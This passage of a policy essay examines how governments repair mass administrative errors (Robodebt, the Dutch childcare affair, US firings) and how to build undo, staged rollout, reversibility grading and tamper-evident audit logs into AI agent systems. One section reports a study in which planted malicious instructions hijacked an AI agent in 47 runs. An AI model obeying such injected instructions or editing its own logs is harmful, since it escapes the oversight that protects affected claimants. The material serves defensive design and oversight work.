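Other employees have brought class actions against several departments before the Merit Systems Protection Board. They argue that the firings were reductions in force, which would give the board jurisdiction and entitle the workers to notice. The board's administrative judge rejected this argument in the cases against Homeland Security and Interior. According to the workers' lawyers in Gupta Wessler's *Brief of Petitioners* (2026), the judge reasoned partly that the agencies had not followed the procedures for a reduction in force. If that reasoning is right, an agency can avoid review by ignoring the procedures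 that the review is meant to enforce. The workers have appealed, and Rosenthal and Schwartz expect a hearing in 2027.

For months during this period, the board lacked enough members to decide appeals, though its administrative judges went on hearing cases. In the September ruling, Alsup wrote that the system for federal employees' complaints had partly broken down and, overstating the problem, that the board had "stopped doing any work at all" (Government Executive (2025)). In July 2026, OPM issued rules that would move several kinds of appeal from the board to OPM itself (Wagner (2026), *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). OPM, which directed the 2025 firings, would then judge some of the complaints that employees now take to an outside tribunal.

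Congress can make reinstatement much easier by ordering it in law. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, agencies laid off more staff. The law that reopened the government in November blocked further layoffs until the end of January and required agencies to reverse those they had made during the shutdown. A judge enforced it within weeks, and the government dropped its appeal on January 2, 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Lawyers Drop Appeal in Legal Battle Over Shutdown Layoffs* (2026)). The probationary employees never had such a recent and specific instruction from Congress to support their case.

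Without such an instruction, delay works against the employees. In July 2026, a First Circuit judge questioned the consequences of cancelling the government's deferred-resignation programme, because workers had accepted its terms more than a year earlier.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

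Like MiDAS, the software averaged a person's income over time, using tax records. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and drew benefits for the other half. Their income for the year was A$26,000, so the software assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight. The person had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but appeared to have hidden A$13,000. Unless they could explain the difference, the department recorded a debt. It could deduct the debt from later benefits, seize tax refunds or take money from bank accounts.

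Officials had used averaging before, but they had also checked cases by hand, often by asking employers for pay records. They completed about 20,000 of these reviews a year. Once the department left recipients to disprove the figure, it could start about 20,000 a week. The arithmetic was already trivial for a computer, so the increase came from dropping the human check.

The government's own lawyers doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on it. But each tribunal decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the software kept producing debts for other people.

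Restitution began with a class action in November 2019, the month the scheme ended. A year later the government agreed to refund the A$751 million and pay A$112 million more, which The Conversation describes as interest. The government also cancelled the debts it had not yet collected. Victims received the A$112 million in 2022.

After the settlement, Australia held a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. The commission released thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in the class action. They supported a more serious claim, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2024 two victims sought to reopen the settlement. A year later the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million in further compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs, and up to A$60 million to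 administer the payments.

Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal in June 2026. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving harm. Those who had not repaid one, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show some loss. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more but requires evidence. The settlement caps compensation for a recognised psychiatric illness at A$50,000.

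Fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, and individual ones should start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone who received one of the first demands in 2015 could therefore wait 13 years for full compensation.

Many others will receive nothing from the second settlement. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, fewer than a third of the people with unlawful debts. Nobody had to register for the first settlement, and one objector told the court that the scheme's victims, many of them poor or vulnerable, were unlikely to realise that they had to register for this one. Another pointed out that people in severe hardship had often been unable to see a doctor or keep the records that would now prove their illness.

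Money cannot repair some of the harm. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death. Beach called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and wrote that no sum could be adequate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Repair has been harder still in the Netherlands, because money was only part of what the government had to put right. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they qualified. Until 2019 it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded the whole allowance back over a small error, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Debts of tens of thousands of euros were common. Officials chose whom to investigate with the help of software that scored applications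 for risk, and for some years one factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It had promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, whatever the size of the original debt. The payment was meant to be quick, but officials first had to work out who qualified. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the authority has accepted more than half. Parents who lost more than €30,000 could seek further compensation, and those individual cases were still going on in 2025. The expected cost rose from about half a billion euros to several billion.

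Old records were a persistent problem because officials had to reconstruct the authority's decisions about each family, sometimes from more than ten years earlier. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. A refund also couldn't restore a marriage or home lost while a family was in debt. Authorities had taken more than a thousand children from affected families into care, although later research did not show that the affair had caused the removals.

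### How well did repair work?

| Case | People affected | Time to a remedy | Money | What remains unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US probationary firings | About 25,000 | Weeks for most; some still waiting after 18 months | Back pay for some | Lost careers, abolished posts, missing back pay |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | Five years to agree refunds; up to 13 for the last compensation | About A$1.4 billion, including refunds and costs | Deaths, illness, people who never registered |
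| Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands of families | Often more than a decade | Several billion euros | Lost homes, broken families |

Robodebt is the best evidence that governments can correct financial errors at scale. The Australian government returned A$751 million to hundreds of thousands of people, and Michigan also refunded millions of dollars after MiDAS. A refund requires little more than a record of who paid what, and the agency that collected the money usually has one. Software could calculate the refunds as quickly as it created the debts. If someone paid a small debt without much hardship, a prompt refund with interest may be almost a full remedy.

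Everything beyond the refunds was slow and expensive. The refunds, both settlements and the costs total about A$1.41 billion, nearly twice what the government had wrongly collected. (The figure of more than A$2.4 billion in news reports appears to include the debts the government cancelled, which were never lawfully owed.) Administering the second settlement may cost A$60 million, or about one dollar for every eight in compensation. It is expensive because it requires finding out how each demand affected each person's life, which payment records don't show.

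The second settlement also depended on documents that the government had kept but not disclosed. Without the Royal Commission, the victims would probably have had to accept A$112 million. Surviving records also helped the American workers, because OPM's emails and template letters showed that the firings had nothing to do with performance, while the false letters alone would have suggested the opposite. An AI agent that dismissed people on a spoken instruction and kept no log would leave a court much less to examine.

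The prospect of paying restitution might still reduce the need for waiting periods if it made agencies more careful. Robodebt offers only weak support for this. Ministers expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the proposal that went to cabinet left out the legal doubts. The scheme did end the month the class action began, so the threat of a large bill may have helped to stop it. But it had already run for more than four years, and taxpayers covered the cost.

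The Back Pay Act would be an even weaker deterrent, because whatever a dismissed employee earns elsewhere reduces what the agency owes. If an agency unlawfully fires an engineer who finds equally well-paid work within a month, it owes only about one month's pay.

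## Building undo and staged rollout into government software

Even if the prospect of a large bill does little to make agencies careful, engineers can limit the harm from mistakes and make them easier to reverse. Most of the techniques are decades old and need no AI. Suppose a benefits agency sets its software to stop payments to 140,000 people whose income seems too high.

### From the order to the missed payment

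In a careless design, the software changes one field in each person's record from "active" to "stopped", and on payday the payment program skips everyone marked "stopped". Afterwards nobody can tell who ordered the change, or which payments it stopped and which a clerk had stopped last year for good reason.

A better design first marks each change as pending. The software writes "stop on June 15, order 417" beside each record without changing its status. Until June 15, the payment program pays everyone as usual, and an official can cancel the whole order with one command. An agency would implement a waiting period this way, though an administrator may be able to move the date earlier unless a time lock prevents it.

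On June 15 the system adds a line to each person's history that reads "stopped" under order 417, and keeps the earlier line that reads "active" from 2023. To reverse the order, an operator finds every line with that number and adds another that restores the earlier status. The people whom the clerk stopped last year stay stopped. Someone still has to check which decisions under the order were right, because the order number doesn't indicate that.

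Keeping the full history can also hurt people. For example, the foreign students' terminations still show in SEVIS even though their records were restored. A reversal should therefore mark the original entry as a mistake, so that the next official doesn't hold it against the person.

Deletion can work in a similar way. The system hides a record from its users but erases it only after a set time. As with backups, that time has to be longer than errors take to surface. Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, learned of Michigan's accusation only the following year. But hiding a record is not enough if a court orders an agency to delete data it should never have held.

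### Steps in other agencies' systems

A program can group several changes within one database so that either all of them take effect or none do. It usually can't do this across systems that belong to different agencies, so engineers use a saga, a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Engineers divide the job into steps and pair each step with another that compensates for it. If a step fails or an official cancels the order, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

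| Step | Compensating step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| End the benefit payment | Restart it and pay the arrears | Late rent, bank charges |
| Ask the housing office to end a rent subsidy | Ask it to reinstate the subsidy | An eviction notice |
| Register past payments as a debt with Treasury | Withdraw the debt | A tax refund that Treasury has already seized |

Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's own working state, would leave all three changes in place. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) also notes this limit of checkpoints.

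Even a cleverer agent can't avoid these costs once it has acted. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that only changes to the tools can reduce them. Engineers can add a cancel function to a system that lacks one, make actions reversible by default, or move irreversible steps to the end of the job. The benefits agency, for example, could register the debt only after the appeal period has ended.

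Zhai and colleagues also tested what an agent should do when its user changes the instructions halfway through. One agent went back only as far as the earliest step that conflicted with the new instructions. It did about as well as an agent that started again, and it wasted about a fifteenth as many steps. The tools were simulated, so the test does not show how well this would work with real agencies' systems.

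### Volume limits and stop switches

A volume limit caps how many actions the software can complete in an hour or a day. At 500 an hour, the 140,000 stops would take nearly 12 days, and a fault noticed after three hours would have reached 1,500 people.

A limit also makes a short waiting period useful again. In the earlier model, a ten-day wait spared nobody when the system ran at machine speed, but a limit of 2,000 stops a day would have cut the total from 140,000 to 8,000.

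The payment system has to enforce the limit. If the agent enforces it, ten copies of the agent can each use the full allowance. The limit should also be based on the number of people affected rather than the number of commands, because a single database command can change every record at once.

A stop switch lets someone outside the program cut off its access to the payment system. Telling the program itself to stop is less reliable, since it may be malfunctioning. In this example, the switch should halt the program that ends benefits but leave the program that pays them running. The switch doesn't reverse anything by itself, so it should also list half-finished cases, such as people who have lost the rent subsidy but not the benefit.

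Public descriptions of AI agents seldom explain how to recover from an agent's mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Of these, 40 clearly described how agents use tools and 37 clearly described activity records. Only two clearly described recovery from a mistake, and only one described how an affected person could challenge an action. Developers may have controls that they don't publish, but an agency that buys an agent based on its documentation may not learn whether anyone can undo the agent's actions.

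### Which actions an agent may take alone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes grading every tool an agent can use by how hard its effects are to reverse. A tool is a single operation, such as reading a file or sending a message. The paper's registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The benefits agency examples in this table are only illustrations.

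| Class | Can someone reverse the effect? | What the agent may do | Share of tools | Example at a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to reverse | Act alone | 62.1% | Looking up a payment history |
| R1, restorable | Yes, in full | Act, then notify someone | 5.8% | Scheduling a stop in the agency's own database |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 3.4% | Withholding one payment for a day |
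| R3, hard to recover | Only with a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 7.3% | Locking a claimant's account |
| R4, irreversible | No | Never act alone | 21.5% | Sending a claimant's file to an outside company |

The 21.5% is a share of the tools in this registry, most of which come from general-purpose software. It does not measure how often agents take irreversible actions, or what share of government acts are irreversible.

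An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever took the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A pending stop can meet all three, but it fails the third once the claimant has received a letter about it and borrowed money to prepare. Under this strict test, giving notice makes it harder to restore the exact prior state, but the chance to object matters more.

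The system treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. If an action counts as restorable only because the software will save a copy first, the software must confirm that the copy exists before it acts. Otherwise the action goes back to its stricter class.

Tool developers already attach labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these are a rough guide to reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into their own classes and got a different result for 118 of 481 tools. The labels cannot indicate that an action is compensable.

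The main weakness is that people may not agree on which class a tool belongs in. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Agreement was worst on R1, the restorable class, where Sufi placed only one of the registry's 31 tools. This matters because an agent may use an R1 tool without asking. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which a government would have to settle in writing.

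Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two existing tests. In 949 of the runs, the testers had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent worked with. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action. Their rules would have paused all 29 actions for approval. A simpler rule, which requires approval before the agent changes anything but lets it read freely, would have paused 18.

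All 11 extra catches came from treating the opening of a web page as a possible leak if the agent had already read data. The rules did this because a request to an outside site can carry information. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reading, the number of catches fell back to 18. The extra protection added only nine approvals across 1,209 harmless runs, raising the total from 1,895 to 1,904. But either rule would interrupt someone about 1.6 times per run, and a replay can't show whether that person would have refused the harmful action or clicked "approve" out of habit.

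### When undo erases someone else's work

Government records usually keep changing before an agency discovers its mistake. Suppose the software wrongly stops a benefit on Monday, and a clerk enters the claimant's new address on Wednesday. If an operator restores Sunday's backup on Friday, this reinstates the benefit but also replaces the new address with the old one.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with small test files. An agent edited a file, and then another writer changed a different paragraph. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

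- Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file and erased the other writer's work every time.
- A cautious rule restored the copy only if nobody had touched the file since. It left the file alone, so the later work survived, but so did the agent's mistake.
- A merge compared the versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's. If both had changed the same line, the merge left the file for a human to sort out.

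In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but also erased the other person's row. The result was worse in a test with Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. After another contributor had saved a later version, the usual undo command removed that version and kept the agent's.

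A safer method is to change a value back only if it is still the one the agent wrote. In the tests, this worked when someone had later edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the command did nothing and the later value remained. In the benefits case, it would restart the payment without changing the address.

These tests used a few artificial files and made the changes one after another, so they can't show how often undo fails in practice. They do show that an agency should rehearse its undo procedure on a copy of realistic data, including changes other people made in the meantime, and check more than whether the old values have returned.

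### How much a reversal may cost

Some reversals are possible but too expensive to rely on. In their planning research, Canonaco and colleagues therefore define an action as reversible within a budget *k* if someone can undo each of its possible outcomes at a cost of no more than *k*.

An action's weak budget is the least that undoing it might take, while its strong budget is the most it could take using a method that is guaranteed to work. In the earlier shopping example, putting an item in the cart has a strong budget of one unit, while placing an order has only a weak budget, of twelve units. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when the strong budget is small and ask a human otherwise.

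An agency could measure the budget in hours of staff time. It would then have to apply the budget to the whole order, because restarts that each take little time add up. The calculation also includes only the losses that its designers put in. If a late payment takes up half an hour of staff time and causes the claimant to lose their home, a budget measured in staff time would count only the half hour.

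### How large the first stage should be

A staged rollout limits the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw. An agency could stop payments to 150 randomly chosen people and check every case before moving on to 3,000, and then to the rest.

If a share *e* of the decisions is wrong, the chance that one random case is right is 1 − *e*. The chance that all *n* cases in a stage are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

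1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance of an error among 150 cases | Among 1,000 | Among 3,000 | People wrongly stopped if all 140,000 go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 2,800 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 700 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 63% | 95% | 140 |

With an error rate of 2%, a first stage of 150 cases would harm about three people and would probably reveal the problem before it reached the other 2,800 or so. But 150 cases without an error do not rule out a lower error rate. At 0.1%, the first stage would contain no errors six times out of seven, which is why the second stage needs thousands of cases.

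The formula assumes above all that the agency recognises an error when it sees one. If checkers notice only half the errors, the chance of catching a 2% error rate in 150 cases falls from 95% to 78%. If they notice one in ten, the chance falls to 26%.

Michigan's MiDAS system ran for almost two years, and the agency later reversed 85% of its unappealed computer-only findings. At that rate, a proper check of two of these findings, picked at random, would have had a 98% chance of turning up at least one wrong one. Someone has to examine the cases, because counting complaints is a poor substitute when people don't know they have been accused.

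Agencies may not have enough staff for these checks. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A staged rollout suits a short-staffed agency better than a review of every case because it needs far fewer checks, but 3,000 careful checks are still a lot of work.

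An agent should not check its own changes. TaskVM, Yang and colleagues' system, uses a separate program to inspect the affected applications afresh and check that the intended values have changed and protected ones have not. In a study with 37 people, participants felt better able to recover from mistakes with TaskVM than with a chat interface, even though the researchers had kept the outcomes the same. An official's confidence in an undo button is therefore weak evidence that the button works.

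The formula also holds only if the first cases resemble the rest. An agency that starts with its simplest files, or with one well-run county, may learn little about the others. Each stage must also last long enough for mistakes to show. If the agency moves on after an hour, the first 150 people won't have missed a payment yet. If it waits until they have had time to respond, everyone in the later stages gets a waiting period, and a court can look at a real case before the order reaches most people.

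Even a careful rollout catches only what the agency counts as a mistake. Averaging income was official policy under Robodebt, so officials could have checked 150 of its debts, found that the software had averaged correctly, and carried on.

### What US policy requires

The main rules for AI in the US government are in memorandum M-25-21, from the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In this memorandum, Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on such things as people's rights, safety or access to government services. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if agencies use it to decide whether someone keeps a benefit, to detect benefit fraud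 or to dismiss staff. For such AI, an agency must:

- test the system before using it and plan for the risks;
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review;
- monitor the system for harm, with periodic human review where feasible;
- train its operators;
- provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm;
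- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply with the required practices, but those practices do not include a waiting period, a volume limit or any way to reverse what the system did. Canada's directive, by contrast, considers how reversible a decision's effects are.

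The memorandum also excludes software that only follows human-written rules, so a federal system like MiDAS would probably fall outside the policy, however many people it accused.

Small pilots are exempt from the full safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. They must still apply the required practices where practicable, and people should be able to opt out when possible. The exemption makes sense for a trial whose results nobody acts on. But in a staged rollout, the first 150 people lose their payments, and the agency might avoid the full safeguards by calling that stage a pilot.

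The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results in the following weeks. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from active use. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Energy Department had relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had published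 no update. Agencies had hardly used waivers.

M-25-21 was still guiding agencies' policies in autumn 2026, but its effect depends heavily on which uses each agency classifies as high-impact. The Small Business Administration reported none in the spring, and by September its inspector general was calling for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In August the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)). The IRS has also been inconsistent in tracking data-quality checks for its high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

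Homeland Security has since given itself more discretion through a new directive, which took effect in September 2026 and lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that these waivers need no independent review and never expire. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so a waiver of something that M-25-21 also requires should still need yearly renewal and a public summary.

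Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 AI use cases at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so if an agency used untested software to stop someone's benefit, that person would have to rely on another law in court.

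## Keeping audit logs out of the acting agency's hands

Someone who sues over a stopped benefit has to prove what the software did, and the agency usually holds the only record. The probationary workers fired in 2025 were lucky that OPM's emails survived. Operators also need the log to reverse actions, because they can undo a particular order only by working back through it.

An agency that controls its own audit log can edit it, lose it or switch it off. The alternative is independent custody, in which someone outside the agency keeps the log.

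### What the log should contain

| Item | Example from a benefits agency | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The full text of order 417 and any prompt based on it | Whether the software did what officials asked |
| Authority | The official who signed the order and the law it relied on | Whether that official had the power to give it |
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and the software around it | Whether the same fault affects other cases |
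| Input data | The claimant's income record as it stood that day | Whether the data was wrong |
| Action | The command sent to the payment system | What to reverse |
| Time | June 15, 9:04:31 am | Whether the act came too early, or after a court order |
| Prior state | "Active" since 2023, $900 a month | What to restore |

The log should record the model version because a language model may treat the same file differently after an update. Even the same version can give different answers to the same question, so the log also has to keep the original output, which a reviewer can't reliably recreate later.

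In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" documenting the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system an agency uses. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file a court examines when someone challenges an agency's decision. One dossier could serve thousands of decisions, which would keep the cost down, but a reviewer would still need a log entry for each act.

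The model's explanation is a poor substitute for the input data because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, the system that acted may also have written the justification for its action.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns any text or file into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint is

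*f*ᵢ = *H*(*f*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

In a toy version of the chain, each entry records how many payments the software stopped in an hour. Each fingerprint is the previous fingerprint multiplied by three, plus the new number, with only the last two digits kept. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint. Suppose someone later changes entry 3 from 45 to 5 to hide 40 of the stops.

| Entry | Payments stopped | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
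|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 66 | 66 |
| 3 | 45, changed to 5 | 43 | 03 |
| 4 | 8 | 37 | 17 |
| 5 | 21 | 32 | 72 |

Entry 4 still contains the old fingerprint, 43, but anyone who recalculates it from the altered entry 3 gets 03. The forger can replace the 43 with 03, but this changes entry 4's own fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 5.

With the toy function, someone could easily alter the log undetected, since changing 45 to 145 would leave every fingerprint the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody is known to have found two inputs with the same fingerprint.

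However, a forger who controls the whole chain can recalculate every fingerprint to the end. The forged chain is then consistent and ends in 72, and the change can be detected only if someone outside the agency has recorded that it used to end in 32. The agency therefore has to give its latest fingerprint to outsiders, such as a court or an auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that logs an organisation keeps entirely in-house may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

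Lodging fingerprints takes few resources, and it reveals almost nothing about the log entries if the agency mixes in a random number to prevent guessing. But the agency has to do it often. If it lodges a fingerprint every midnight and its software stops 140,000 payments in an hour one afternoon, someone has until midnight to rewrite the log.

### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

An outsider checking one entry in a hash chain may have to work through thousands of others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting fingerprints in pairs, until one fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log.

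In a log of eight entries, someone who holds entry 3 needs three more fingerprints to check that it belongs under the root: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. Doubling the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so 140,000 entries need at most 18, or less than 600 bytes. A benefits agency could send each claimant their own entry and a proof, and a charity could check the entry against the root without seeing anyone else's file. The log's keeper can also prove that today's tree contains yesterday's entries unchanged.

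The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove they are genuine. In 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued such certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed the logs so that anyone can look for certificates a site's owner never requested.

Chrome and Safari enforce logging by rejecting any new certificate that lacks signed receipts from approved logs, so an attacker who keeps a false certificate out of the logs can't use it against most people. Outsiders also compare the log roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people.

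A government payment system could refuse any command to stop a benefit unless it came with a receipt from an outside custodian, much as some web browsers reject a site's certificate without proof that it was publicly logged. The agent could then neither skip the logging nor change an entry afterwards. Canada's guidance already advises that an agent must be unable to alter its own log. Unlike certificate logs, these logs could not be public, because benefit files contain confidential information.

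### Missing and false entries

Cryptography protects only what someone has recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that chains an AI agent's log entries and stores fingerprints of the log on a blockchain. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, and the system can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. An entry can also be false when it is written, and the hash chain will then preserve the false entry.

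Both problems arose in the British Post Office scandal. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office required subpostmasters, the self-employed managers of its branches, to use Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu had built and ran. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

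Subpostmasters could see only limited reports of their own transactions. Fujitsu held the detailed audit data, and the Post Office decided when to ask for it. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and defendants could hardly produce that evidence without the audit data.

For years the Post Office denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely. In December 2019, High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. In the older version of the Horizon accounting system, staff could insert a transaction that looked as if the subpostmaster had made it. Until 2015, the logs of Fujitsu's most powerful accounts showed at most when someone had logged on and off, not what they had done.

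Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024. A copy of the data held by a neutral party would have helped the defendants, because their own experts could have looked for bugs. But to detect an entry inserted under a subpostmaster's name, an investigator would also have needed a separate record of what Fujitsu's staff did, which barely existed.

### The missing logs at the labour board

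In April 2025, Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), told Congress that DOGE staff had obtained extraordinary access to the agency's systems that March. The NLRB handles complaints about unfair treatment of workers, so its systems hold witness testimony and the names of people trying to form unions.

Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025) contains Berulis's sworn declaration. Normally, NLRB staff who needed high-level access had to give a reason and get approval, and even the highest level Berulis could request lasted an hour at most. Berulis says that on March 3 a manager passed on instructions to create "tenant owner" accounts for DOGE without keeping any logs or records of them. These accounts were to have more power than the agency's chief information officer had. Berulis says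 that someone with such an account can hide, redirect or delete logs, and that only Microsoft, which hosts the system, could stop them.

Berulis later found a large gap in the network records and a monitoring tool switched off. About 10 gigabytes of data appeared to have left the case management system. He could not determine who had taken it or which files it included.

An NLRB spokesman denied that DOGE had asked for or received access and said the agency had investigated and found no breach, according to NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). NPR (2025) reported in May that the agency's inspector general had since opened an investigation.

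A year later, GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) covered April 16 to July 25, 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally assigned to the agency. GAO found no sign-ins by either. GAO left out March, the month in dispute, to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's work. NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE had first contacted them on April 15, the day after Berulis's disclosure.

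The NLRB had approved one of the two staff to purge documents from its personnel files and process pay actions, although this person never collected a laptop. GAO could not verify these access levels because the NLRB had deleted the accounts in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) treats this as the loss of records showing what DOGE accessed. In GAO's narrower account, the agency deleted accounts after the assignments had ended, which can be routine, and GAO could still examine the sign-in logs for the main network accounts.

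Nobody has publicly settled what happened in March. The inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), published in April, gives no finding on it, but lists two recommendations from August 2025 that the agency had not yet carried out, which were to log events as federal policy requires and to review its privileged accounts every year. Poor logging might therefore explain some of the gaps. Berulis also acknowledged that the agency had many generic administrator accounts whose use nobody audited.

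A copy of the logs held outside the agency could have settled much of this in days. If the records had stopped arriving on March 3, the custodian would have noticed the gap at once and could have asked why.

### Records law in the United States

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve adequate records of their decisions and essential transactions. These records would plausibly include an AI agent's log. Each agency runs its own records program and keeps the records while it uses them. The Act requires an agency head to notify the Archivist of the United States, who leads the National Archives, of any actual or threatened unlawful deletion.

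Having a separate official help recover an agency's records can do little when senior officials are involved. In March 2025, several cabinet members used the messaging app Signal to discuss military strikes in Yemen, with messages set to delete automatically. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued. Marco Rubio was a defendant both as the Secretary of State who took part in the chat and as the acting Archivist who was supposed to help recover the messages.

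The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025) sets out the limits on enforcement:

- Outsiders cannot sue over an employee who destroys records against the agency's own rules. They can sue only if the rules are inadequate or if officials fail to seek enforcement.
- The agencies' written rules were adequate, because they told staff to copy such messages to an official system within 20 days.
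- An agency head must start a recovery action for records that someone has removed, but this duty does not extend to records that someone has deleted.
- The Archivist must ask the attorney general to act in either case, but the attorney general can apparently refuse.

The judge, James Boasberg, ordered the officials to report messages at risk of deletion and ordered Rubio to refer the matter to the attorney general. The court could do nothing about messages that were already gone. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, another lawsuit revealed 13 more Signal groups of senior officials, including one that deleted messages every eight hours. Even the fast restraining order in the birthright citizenship case took two days, longer than that group kept its messages.

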